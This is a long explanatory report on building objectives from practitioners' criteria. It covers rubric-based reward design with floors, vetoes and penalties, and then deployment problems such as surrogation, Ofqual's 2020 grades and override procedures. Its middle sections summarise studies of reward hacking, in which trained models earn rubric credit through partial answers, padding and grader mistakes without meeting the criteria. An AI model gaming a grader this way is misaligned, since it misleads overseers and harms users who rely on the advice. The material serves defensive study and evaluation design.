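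Existing records can sometimes show that practitioners' disagreement does not come from differences between their cases. Ho mentions that some immigration judges in New York grant asylum to 6 per cent of applicants and others to 91 per cent, although the court assigns cases without regard to their merits. Differences between applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The gap could come from error or from differing values, and to find out which, the court would still need to ask the judges about the same cases.

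Averaging practitioners' answers does the most harm when they disagree because their local conditions differ. Suppose extension workers in the hills say farmers should sow on 20 October, while those in the valley, where fields flood, say 20 November. The average is about 5 November, which is too late for the hills and too early for the valley. Both groups are right, so the system should take into account whether the field floods. Another round of discussion might even persuade one group to give up a correct answer.

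Conflicts of values remain after everyone has the same facts. In the earlier invented example, three women were waiting for one phone call. A call would raise Asha's chance of listening by 30 percentage points, Meena's by 25 and Lata's by 5. Two health workers accept these figures. One ranks the women in that order because she wants the call to do as much good as possible. The other puts Lata first, then Meena, then Asha, because Lata is at high risk and nobody else will ask how she is. Under the Borda rule, each woman gets 2 points. A third health worker could break the tie, but her vote would not show that either of the others was wrong.

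Someone who answers to the women and their families has to make that decision, after hearing from some of them. She might reserve one call in ten for women like Lata, or let each district set its own share. For a language model, the team could accept either answer, as Digital Green did when organic and chemical methods were both reasonable, and award points only for what practitioners agree on. Whatever she decides, the team should record the reason, the objections and a date to review the decision. If Lata's health worker asks why the system never phones Lata, the team should name the person who decided rather than cite a weight of 0.4.

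## Protecting practitioners' criteria while the system is trained

Even after practitioners have agreed on a criterion and its weight, training can produce a system that fails to meet it. The model may make up the lost points elsewhere, meet only the part of the criterion that is easy to measure, or write something that the grader mistakes for what practitioners wanted. A criterion can also stop affecting training because every answer gets the same mark on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover these failures, because it concerns considerations missing from the objective.

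### How a weighted sum trades a criterion away

Suppose Esther's service scores its advice by giving a weight of 0.7 to the metric, which is the expected harvest, and 0.3 to the practitioners' criterion, which is how well the family would cope if the rains failed.

| Invented advice | Harvest | Coping with a bad year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hybrid maize on the whole field, with fertiliser on credit | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695 |
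| B: hybrid on a third of the field, local maize on the rest | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.690 |

A scores 0.005 higher, so training would push the model towards advice that Esther would never give. Requiring at least 0.5 on the second score would rule A out.

Changing the weights helps less. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35, B beats A by 0.680 to 0.653. But if the model then finds advice that scores 1.0 on harvest and still only 0.10 on coping, that advice wins with 0.685.

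Weights can also mislead because of how the grader uses its scale. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can add unequal amounts to the reward, even when the grader correctly tells good answers from bad. If the grader gives 0.9 or 0.2 for whether an answer states a dose, but 0.6 or 0.5 for whether the family would cope, the dose has seven times the influence.

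*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on a weighted sum harmed a model's medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria for individual conversations, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the general criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in text.

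A rubric may give no more points for correctly deciding whether a baby needs urgent care than for reminding the parent about fluids, which is much easier to write. The researchers found this weakness before any training by editing 300 answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Any team can run this test, and *RubricArmor* (2026) also argues for repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

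The researchers then tried several remedies on the same medical data.

| Training | Physicians' general criteria | Criteria for each conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
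| ProRubric: rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, but even with the best of these rewards, the model scored far below its starting point on the physicians' criteria. Training it to imitate example answers from the same data, with no rubric reward, raised that score to 66.3 and did about as well as ProRubric on the other score. Imitation lowered the model's marks on medical exam questions, but a team that has good answers from practitioners should probably try it first. A language model gave all these scores. The equivalent of the physicians' score also fell in science and dialogue, though by less, and it rose in creative writing.

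### How a model earns credit without meeting a criterion

Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways its designers did not intend. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished hacking that exploits the grader's mistakes from hacking that exploits gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies, not used in training, checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had just begun to credit and counted a credit as wrong if all three checkers rejected it.

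With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The checkers agreed with human experts only about as well as the stronger grader did, so some of that grader's apparent mistakes may be the checkers' mistakes.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types of mistake. The examples here are invented.

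| The grader's mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Asks about the grain store and chooses a variety to suit it | Asks about the store, then recommends the hybrid regardless |
| Credits something the answer never states | 34.6% | Warns that the farmer must repay the loan even if the crop fails | Says that the cooperative offers loans |
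| Accepts a related but different point | 29.4% | Says that weevils eat hybrid grain faster | Says to keep maize dry |

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes, but the proportions were nearly the same for both graders. Partial credit is especially likely to hurt practitioners, because the easy half of a criterion is often the half that anyone could have written. A team can have the grader check each half separately but give points only when both hold. If each half earns its own points, the model can again earn points for the easy half alone.

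A stronger grader did not solve the problem of an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent.

| Quality | Before training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
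| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while 8.6 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but slightly lowered the share of the second kind. This suggests a cause but does not prove one, because the judges' instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer may also have counted against the trained model. Still, the result fits Spangher and colleagues' warning that training on written criteria can move a model away from unstated preferences.

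### Criteria that stop affecting training

GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so a criterion that every answer in the group passes, or every answer fails, cancels out. Raising the criterion's weight from 3 to 300 would not change this.

*RuACT* (2026) measured how often a criterion fails to distinguish between answers when Qwen3-4B trains on medical questions with eight answers each. Across 122,768 pairings of a criterion with a question, all eight answers failed 25.19 per cent of the time and all eight passed 35.69 per cent of the time. The model therefore learned nothing from about 61 per cent of the pairings.

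If every answer passes a criterion, training on it may have worked, and the team should keep the criterion. A criterion that every answer fails is more worrying, because it may describe something that practitioners know to do but the model never does. The model can often meet such a criterion when told to. In a test of 100 such cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the success rate from 1.13 to 91.25 per cent.

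In the proposed repair, when all eight answers fail a criterion, the same model writes another answer with the criterion in its prompt. If this answer earns a higher total reward than any of the eight, training moves the model towards answering as it would with the criterion in the prompt, even though users' prompts will not contain it. When all eight pass, a language model proposes finer criteria that share the original's weight. For example, "gives the dose" could lead to "gives the dose in a measure the farmer has at home".

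After training with the repair, the model met 42.9 per cent of the criteria that every answer had failed at first, in at least one of eight tries, compared with 35.0 per cent after ordinary training. The finer criteria raised the reward's agreement with an independent judge only slightly, from 57.7 to 60.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The repair needs extra computation. Because a language model writes the finer criteria, practitioners should approve them before they count towards the reward.

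### Floors and vetoes

A floor stops the model from making up for a failure with points elsewhere. In *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, the score is G × (weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight), where G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. In a manufacturing task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), instructions for a cutting machine must pass a collision check before the shape of the part earns any points. In *CARE* (2026), failing a criterion that forbids a known way of gaming the rubric overrides the other criteria.

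Floors can leave some room for imperfect answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer can fall slightly short on one essential criterion, but it scores zero if it gets less than 0.5 on any of them or only partly meets two or more.

A team should check that failing a veto criterion actually rules an answer out. *OG-Rank* (2025), a clinical ranking system, scores five aspects of an answer from −3 to 3. Failing a veto check on safety sets the safety score to −3, but the system still adds up all five scores. If the weights are equal, an answer with −3 for safety and 3 for everything else averages 1.8, which is higher than the 1.4 average of a safe answer with 3 for safety and 1 for everything else.

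The main drawback of a strict floor is that the model learns less. With a floor of 0.5, advice that scores 0.10 and advice that scores 0.49 both get zero, so training cannot favour the better one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all of a rubric's criteria into one all-or-nothing group and found that about two thirds of the sets of answers had identical rewards. A team can avoid some of this loss by scoring failures according to how far they fall below the floor, here −0.40 and −0.01. Advice that passes always scores above zero, so a failure can never outscore it.

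### When floors multiply

If one group of practitioners gets a floor, others will want one, and eventually there may be so many floors that no answer passes them all. Suppose each floor independently rejects a fifth of answers, and the model writes eight answers to each question.

| Floors | Answers that pass them all | Questions on which all eight answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
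| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 91% |

Real floors would probably overlap, since a bad answer often fails several at once, but twenty would still be far too many. The objection is a good reason to allow few floors. The team can ask whoever proposes one whether any gain elsewhere would justify going below it. If Esther would accept a slightly greater risk in a bad year for twice the harvest, her criterion needs a weight instead of a floor, or a lower floor.

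The team should also test each floor on answers that good practitioners have written. A floor that rejects some of these answers is too strict or needs an exception, as the standard dose of fluid did for Adam Hart's patient. If each floor accepts most of the answers but no answer meets every floor, some floors probably conflict, and someone with authority has to decide which ones take priority.

Grouping criteria as ProRubric does is a compromise. An answer must meet every criterion in a group to get credit for that group, but failing one group doesn't affect its credit for the others. A version that allowed partial credit within each group did about as well, scoring 36.3 on the physicians' criteria compared with 36.8. A model can still make up for failing one group by doing well on another, so a criterion that protects someone's life needs its own minimum score.

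### Penalties for harm and diminishing returns

Penalties can correct some of the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Practitioners can help write them if the team asks what would make them stop a trainee mid-consultation. A simple deduction may not be enough, because the model can earn the points back. In ProRubric, each group of criteria has a failure clause for errors such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to answers, the weighted sum rose by 0.3 points, while ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8.

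The effect on the trained model was less clear. It scored 34.5 on the physicians' criteria without failure clauses in the rubric and 36.8 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even with failure clauses, the rubric needs points for useful content, because nobody can list every way an answer might do harm and a model can avoid most penalties by saying very little.

Another protection makes each further gain on the metric worth less. If the service uses the square root of the harvest score, A's total becomes 0.7 × √0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.712 and B's becomes 0.7 × √0.75 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.771, so B scores higher. Unlike a floor, this does not reject any answer outright, so the model can still learn from all of them.

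It also guarantees less, because advice that scored 0.95 on harvest and 0.30 on coping would get 0.772 and narrowly beat B, even though its coping score is well below the floor of 0.5. The curve can harm a family that is short of food, since the last part of the harvest may matter most to them, so the team should ask practitioners where extra yield stops being useful.

### Caution in situations nobody considered

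Floors and penalties protect only the criteria that someone thought to include. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for a system to be careful about what its designer did not anticipate. In their example, Alice expects a robot to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which her reward does not cover, and it may drive straight in if it follows the reward literally.

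The method treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose a reward that led to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind. If her true weights are w*, the probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to e^(β w*·φ̃), where φ̃ describes what the robot does in that setting when it follows w̃, such as how much grass it crosses, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since the setting had no lava, her choice is just as likely if she hates lava as if she doesn't mind it.

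The robot then compares plans by their worst case. Suppose a detour scores 7, and a short route through lava scores 9 if the lava doesn't matter. If crossing the lava could change the score by −5, 0 or 5, the short route could score 4, 9 or 14. Its average is higher than the detour's score but its worst case is lower, so the robot takes the detour.

In small simulated worlds, robots using this method mostly avoided the lava. They did less well when Alice's reward relied on a program that first sorted the terrain into types, because this made it harder to infer what she wanted and how unsure to be about it. They would also avoid good things that were unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold. An advice service that worked this way might never recommend a new drought-resistant crop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. In an extension service,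 Esther would be a good person to ask.

Inverse reward design cannot replace elicitation, because it assumes that the designer's reward works well in the original setting. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, keeps this assumption. If weevils were already eating the maize on the farms where developers tested their reward, and nobody noticed, the method would infer that weevils do not matter.

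*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions planning for the worst case as one of several ways to be cautious. A team can borrow this idea by scoring each answer under every set of weights that practitioners consider reasonable and using the lowest total as its reward. If the weight on harvest could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, A's lowest total is 0.525 and B's is 0.650, so B gets the higher reward.

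### Practitioner review kept out of training

A team cannot use a rubric score to detect a problem the rubric leaves out, so some judgement has to stay outside training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

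They also tested a simple protection, which leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step so that the model cannot keep relying on the same tricks. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score in science was 57.4 with the larger share left out and 50.4 without this protection. But the unprotected model had peaked at 67.5, so stopping training then would have helped more. A team that uses both methods should include every floor at every step.

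Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped improving. In their main runs, the signal came within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' score peaked. Because the signal depends on the rubric, it cannot reveal a consideration that the rubric omits.

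A team could set aside 40 real questions and have practitioners compare the current model's answers with an earlier version's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which version wrote which answer. The team should never train the model on their verdicts. These reviews need to start early, because in a rerun of the medical training with a weighted sum, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

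At three minutes per comparison, each review takes a practitioner two hours. A result of 24 to 16 against the new version could easily be chance, so the team should repeat the review with other questions before it acts. Chance would produce a result of 27 to 13 much less often. If the decline is real, the team should go back to the earlier version and ask the reviewers what got worse before it changes the rubric. If the team chooses a version by its review results, those results will slightly overstate how good it is, so the team needs to keep a few questions unused for the final test.

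The team should also check that its reviewers can spot reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave graders known biases so that they could see when a model began to exploit those biases. A team can similarly plant a few answers that mention the grain store and then ignore it. If the reviewers approve these, they may be reading too quickly, and the team should give them fewer answers at a time.

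## Protecting practitioners' judgement once the system is in use

Floors and outside reviews protect practitioners' criteria during training, but an organisation can still neglect them once it starts using the system. A manager who sees a score every morning may start trying to improve the score rather than the work it is meant to measure. Staff who can see that a recommendation is wrong may follow it anyway, because overriding it takes extra time or counts against them.

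### When a measure becomes the goal

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave the name surrogation to managers' common mistake of treating a measure as the thing it stands for. Suppose a health office wants mothers to learn from recorded messages and counts how many listen for 30 seconds. An official who would be pleased even if every mother hung up after 31 seconds has surrogated. Unlike someone gaming the measure, this official has stopped noticing that it differs from the real goal.

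In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when people's pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, had 80 online workers play managers, and those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Performance pay may not be necessary, since the study *Surrogation* found that the mere presence of a measure was enough. A dashboard can therefore change what staff pursue even if nobody's bonus depends on it.

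The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by the number of products it sold each customer. Its employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. An article in the NZ Herald presents this as surrogation, in which people come to treat a measure as if it were the goal, but it also mentions sales quotas, incentives and a permissive culture. Some employees presumably knew that a secret account did nothing for the customer.

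An experiment by Jeremiah Bentley, described in Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, suggests a remedy. Experienced chess players studied positions and bet on which side would win. They also saw the material count, which compares the pieces left on the board but ignores where they stand. In one pair of positions, a chess program gave the stronger side almost the same advantage both times, though that side was four points ahead on material in the first position and level in the second.

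The chess players bet on positions for themselves, then for a boss who divided a bonus among four of them, then for themselves again. The boss saw the material counts and the bets but never the board. Every player wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only one group knew that the boss would read them. That group went on betting as before, while the other began to favour positions with a lead in material and kept doing so after the boss had gone. Writing explanations protected the players' judgement only when the boss was going to read them. The article gives no effect sizes, and a chess position is much tidier than a farm or a hospital ward.

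### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19. Schools instead submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years. According to Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020), the model adjusted grades in each subject based on the school's past results and on how its current pupils' earlier exam results compared with those of previous years' pupils. Except in small classes, the model assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

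Suppose nobody at a school has got higher than a B in physics for years, and this year's class has earlier results similar to those of previous classes. A pupil whom the teacher considers the best she has ever taught would probably get a B, because the model used the teacher's judgement that the pupil was first in the class but not her judgement of how good the pupil was.

The table shows what happened to A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Its figures come from Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020), Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) and Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020).

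| Outcome | Share of grades |
|---|---|
| Model lowered the school's grade by one | 35.6% |
| Model lowered it by two | 3.3% |
| Model raised it | 2.3% |
| A or A* in the schools' grades | 37.7% |
| A or A* after the model | 27.6% |
| A or A* in the 2019 exams | 25.2% |

The Department for Education replied in *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) that 60 per cent of grades matched those teachers had submitted and 96 per cent were within one grade of them. However, a difference of one grade can be enough for a pupil to lose a university place.

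The model did correct a real error. Teachers as a group had almost certainly been too generous, since their grades would have raised the share of top grades by half in a year. But the model could not identify which pupils' grades were too high, and it lowered poorer pupils' results more. Schools Week reported that the share of the poorest pupils with a C or above fell by 10.4 percentage points during the process, compared with 8.3 for the best-off. Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias, and the gap could have arisen because teachers overestimated poorer pupils by more.

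After a public outcry, the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. This restored the teachers' judgement, but also their tendency to grade generously. Ofqual might have avoided both disregarding teachers' judgement and accepting it wholesale by showing schools the calculated grades before pupils saw them and letting teachers contest individual grades with evidence such as marked coursework.

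### Length of care at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected.

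If the tool projects a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, an employee could let one patient stay an extra week but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. Either way, the goal turns a forecast of how long patients usually stay into an instruction about how long they should stay.

The company denies using the tool this way. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That could be true of the formal decision even if managers judged the staff involved by the number of days. A team that wants to know whether its own tool is really advisory should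 therefore look at staff targets as well as the official description.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the nH Predict tool overrode doctors' decisions. In February 2025, a federal court dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. In August, the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed the company's attempt to add a new defence. The allegations have not yet gone to trial. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that a judge also allowed part of a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, against the insurer Humana, to proceed.

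### Child-welfare workers who noticed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. At the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to.

For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the workers' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Although they could not see the correct score, they had heard what the caller said.

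Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of the workers' decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, compared with 9 under the workers. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits. But the county never meant the algorithm to decide alone, and a smaller gap does not show that the right children got help. The results on accuracy were more mixed.

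### Overrides that make decisions worse

Practitioners also override good recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

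Formulas often forecast better than people, so a practitioner usually needs information that the formula leaves out to justify overriding it. In Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

Esther, the invented extension worker, might override advice to plant hybrid maize for any of four reasons.

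| Esther's reason | Is the override likely to help? |
|---|---|
| She saw weevil dust in the grain store | Yes, if the system has no information about storage |
| A family she advised last month lost its hybrid crop | Probably not, because one recent failure says little about this farm |
| The farmer is old and may struggle with the weeding | Probably not, if the system has already allowed for his age |
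| The family would rather have a safe harvest than a large one | Yes, but the yield metric will record it as a mistake |

Studies that score overrides against the outcome an algorithm predicts can show whether a judge forecasts better than the algorithm. But if a practitioner overrides a recommendation because the objective leaves something out, her decision will score worse on that objective even when it is right.

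### What Ghanaian extension officers changed

A team can learn from a record of overrides, such as the one for the 135 crop-protection reports in *Pezego-HITL*. Extension officers approved 102 of the AI's drafts unchanged and edited another 14 without altering the advice. They changed the other 19 substantively, editing an average of 38 per cent of the words. Some of these 19 needed more than one kind of change. The last column lists possible responses for a team.

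| What officers changed | Reports | Examples | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and dose of pesticide | 16 | Local brand names; 30 to 40 ml per knapsack sprayer | Add brands and practical measures to the database |
| Safety | 9 | Protective clothing; keeping spray away from water | Add criteria to the rubric, with a floor for the most dangerous omissions |
| Field inspection and weeding | 9 | Walking the field in a Z pattern; checking in the morning or evening | Add these steps to the model's instructions |

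The system logs these edits so that its developers can improve the prompts and find gaps in the pesticide database. *Pezego-HITL* does not test whether later advice improved as a result.

The system also stores approved advice and reuses it for similar cases, which it did for about 60 per cent of 1,240 simulated reports. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly. The system then calculates 0.6 × the match in location + 0.4 × the match in the description of the damage, and reuses the advice if the total is at least 0.83. When the location matches perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. The formula doesn't account for whether the second farmer owns protective clothing or can afford the spray. Reusing advice can spread an officer's mistakes to many farmers, as well as her good corrections.

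The study assumed that the officers' edits were correct and did not track the crops to check. The reports came from training sessions, where officers probably had more time than they would in a busy season. An officer supports about 1,480 farmers on average, though the number varies widely.

Of the 30 officers surveyed, 25 agreed that being able to edit the advice was important, and 14 agreed that they had noticed AI mistakes. The paper's text describes the second result as mistakes in nearly half of cases, but its table shows that it was nearly half of officers who had noticed mistakes. The result therefore does not conflict with the much smaller share of reports that needed changes.

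More worryingly, the evaluation treats editing purely as a burden. Its measure of supervision workload, which the designers try to keep low, rises with the number of drafts officers change and how much they change. An officer who approved every draft without reading it would therefore get the best possible score. In a separate survey, 34 of 36 farmers said they trusted advice more when they knew an officer had checked it, so careless approval could mislead them badly.

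### A working procedure

A service can protect useful overrides, and learn from them, with five rules.

**1. Staff can override the system without penalty.** Managers do not set targets for how often staff follow the system or mention the rate in appraisals. Requiring a form and a phone call to disagree is also a penalty if agreeing takes one click. Overriding the system on a dangerous decision may require a second opinion, but the supervisor should then also check a sample of cases where staff agreed with the system. Legal limits, such as the maximum dose on a pesticide label, still apply to everyone.

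**2. The practitioner records a reason for each override.** One sentence is enough. The practitioner also marks whether the system lacked a fact, got a fact wrong or gave too little importance to something that matters. A menu of ready-made reasons would be quicker, but it cannot include a consideration that nobody has thought of yet.

**3. Every month, a small group reads the reasons staff give.** The group includes practitioners and an engineer who can change the objective, and it tells staff what it did in response. In a hypothetical month, Esther's colleagues override 60 of 400 recommendations.

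| Reason | Overrides | What the group finds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain will spoil in the farmer's store | 22 | A second worker prefers the override in 19 cases | Record storage and add it to the objective |
| The farmer is already in debt | 14 | A second worker prefers the override in 12 | Ask about debt before recommending a purchase |
| The rains will be late | 16 | They were late in 5 of the 16 places | Show staff the weather forecast and its past accuracy |
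| No clear reason | 8 | A second worker prefers the override in 4 | Interview the workers about these cases |

The second worker knows the facts of each case but not which advice came from the system. She may share her colleagues' blind spots, so the group should also compare harvests where it can, and read about 20 of the 340 accepted recommendations in case everyone missed the same problem.

**4. Practitioners approve changes to the objective.** These include new weights, floors and data fields, and a new grader model, which can change what earns a reward even if nobody edits the rubric. Before a change, an engineer reruns last month's cases and shows practitioners which recommendations would be different. The group then decides whether to make the change, and keeps the old version, the date and the reasons. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*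 (2013), Choi and colleagues found that people were less prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, when they had helped to choose the strategy, but not when they had only deliberated about it. This is a reason to let practitioners vote on changes rather than just brief them.

Urgent safety fixes can go ahead at once, but should expire after two weeks unless the practitioners approve them. Practitioners can use their vote to protect their own jobs, so the people the system serves also need a say. Someone accountable to both groups should be able to overrule either, with a written explanation.

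**5. The team sets dates for asking again.** For a farming service, it is sensible to ask after the first harvest and then once a year. The team should ask sooner if there is a new law, a new model or an expansion into another district. It should also ask people who have stopped using the system, because their objections will no longer appear in the log.

### When staff stop objecting

If the share of recommendations that staff override falls from 15 to 4 per cent in a year, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped challenging it. To find out, the team can plant 20 draft recommendations containing mistakes that a competent practitioner should notice, and withdraw any that get through before they reach a farmer. If staff caught 17 of the 20 last year and catch only 6 this year, the drop in overrides suggests that they are challenging the system less. The team should tell staff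 that it runs such tests and that no manager will see individual results.

Several other signs are worth investigating, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve drafts within seconds | The cases are routine | See whether they slow down for difficult ones |
| Every recorded reason has the same wording | Staff keep meeting one real gap | Ask for the details of three recent cases |
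| Two people make most of the overrides | They handle the hardest cases | Give colleagues some of the same cases |
| Nearly all overrides choose the cheaper option | The system recommends too much | Ask whether staff have a budget target |
| Staff enter false data to get the answer they want | The form has no place for the truth | Ask anonymously, then fix the form |
| No override has changed the objective in six months | The objective already covers what matters | Ask staff what they have stopped reporting |

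New staff are at particular risk, because if they always see the recommendation first, they may never learn to judge a case without it. The service can have everyone decide one case in 20 before the system shows its answer. This gives newcomers practice, which is more useful if they later learn how the case turned out. It also shows how often staff disagree with the system when it has not influenced them. If they reach a different decision in 15 per cent of these cases but override the recommendation in only 4 per cent of the rest, they are probably accepting some recommendations they would not have made themselves.
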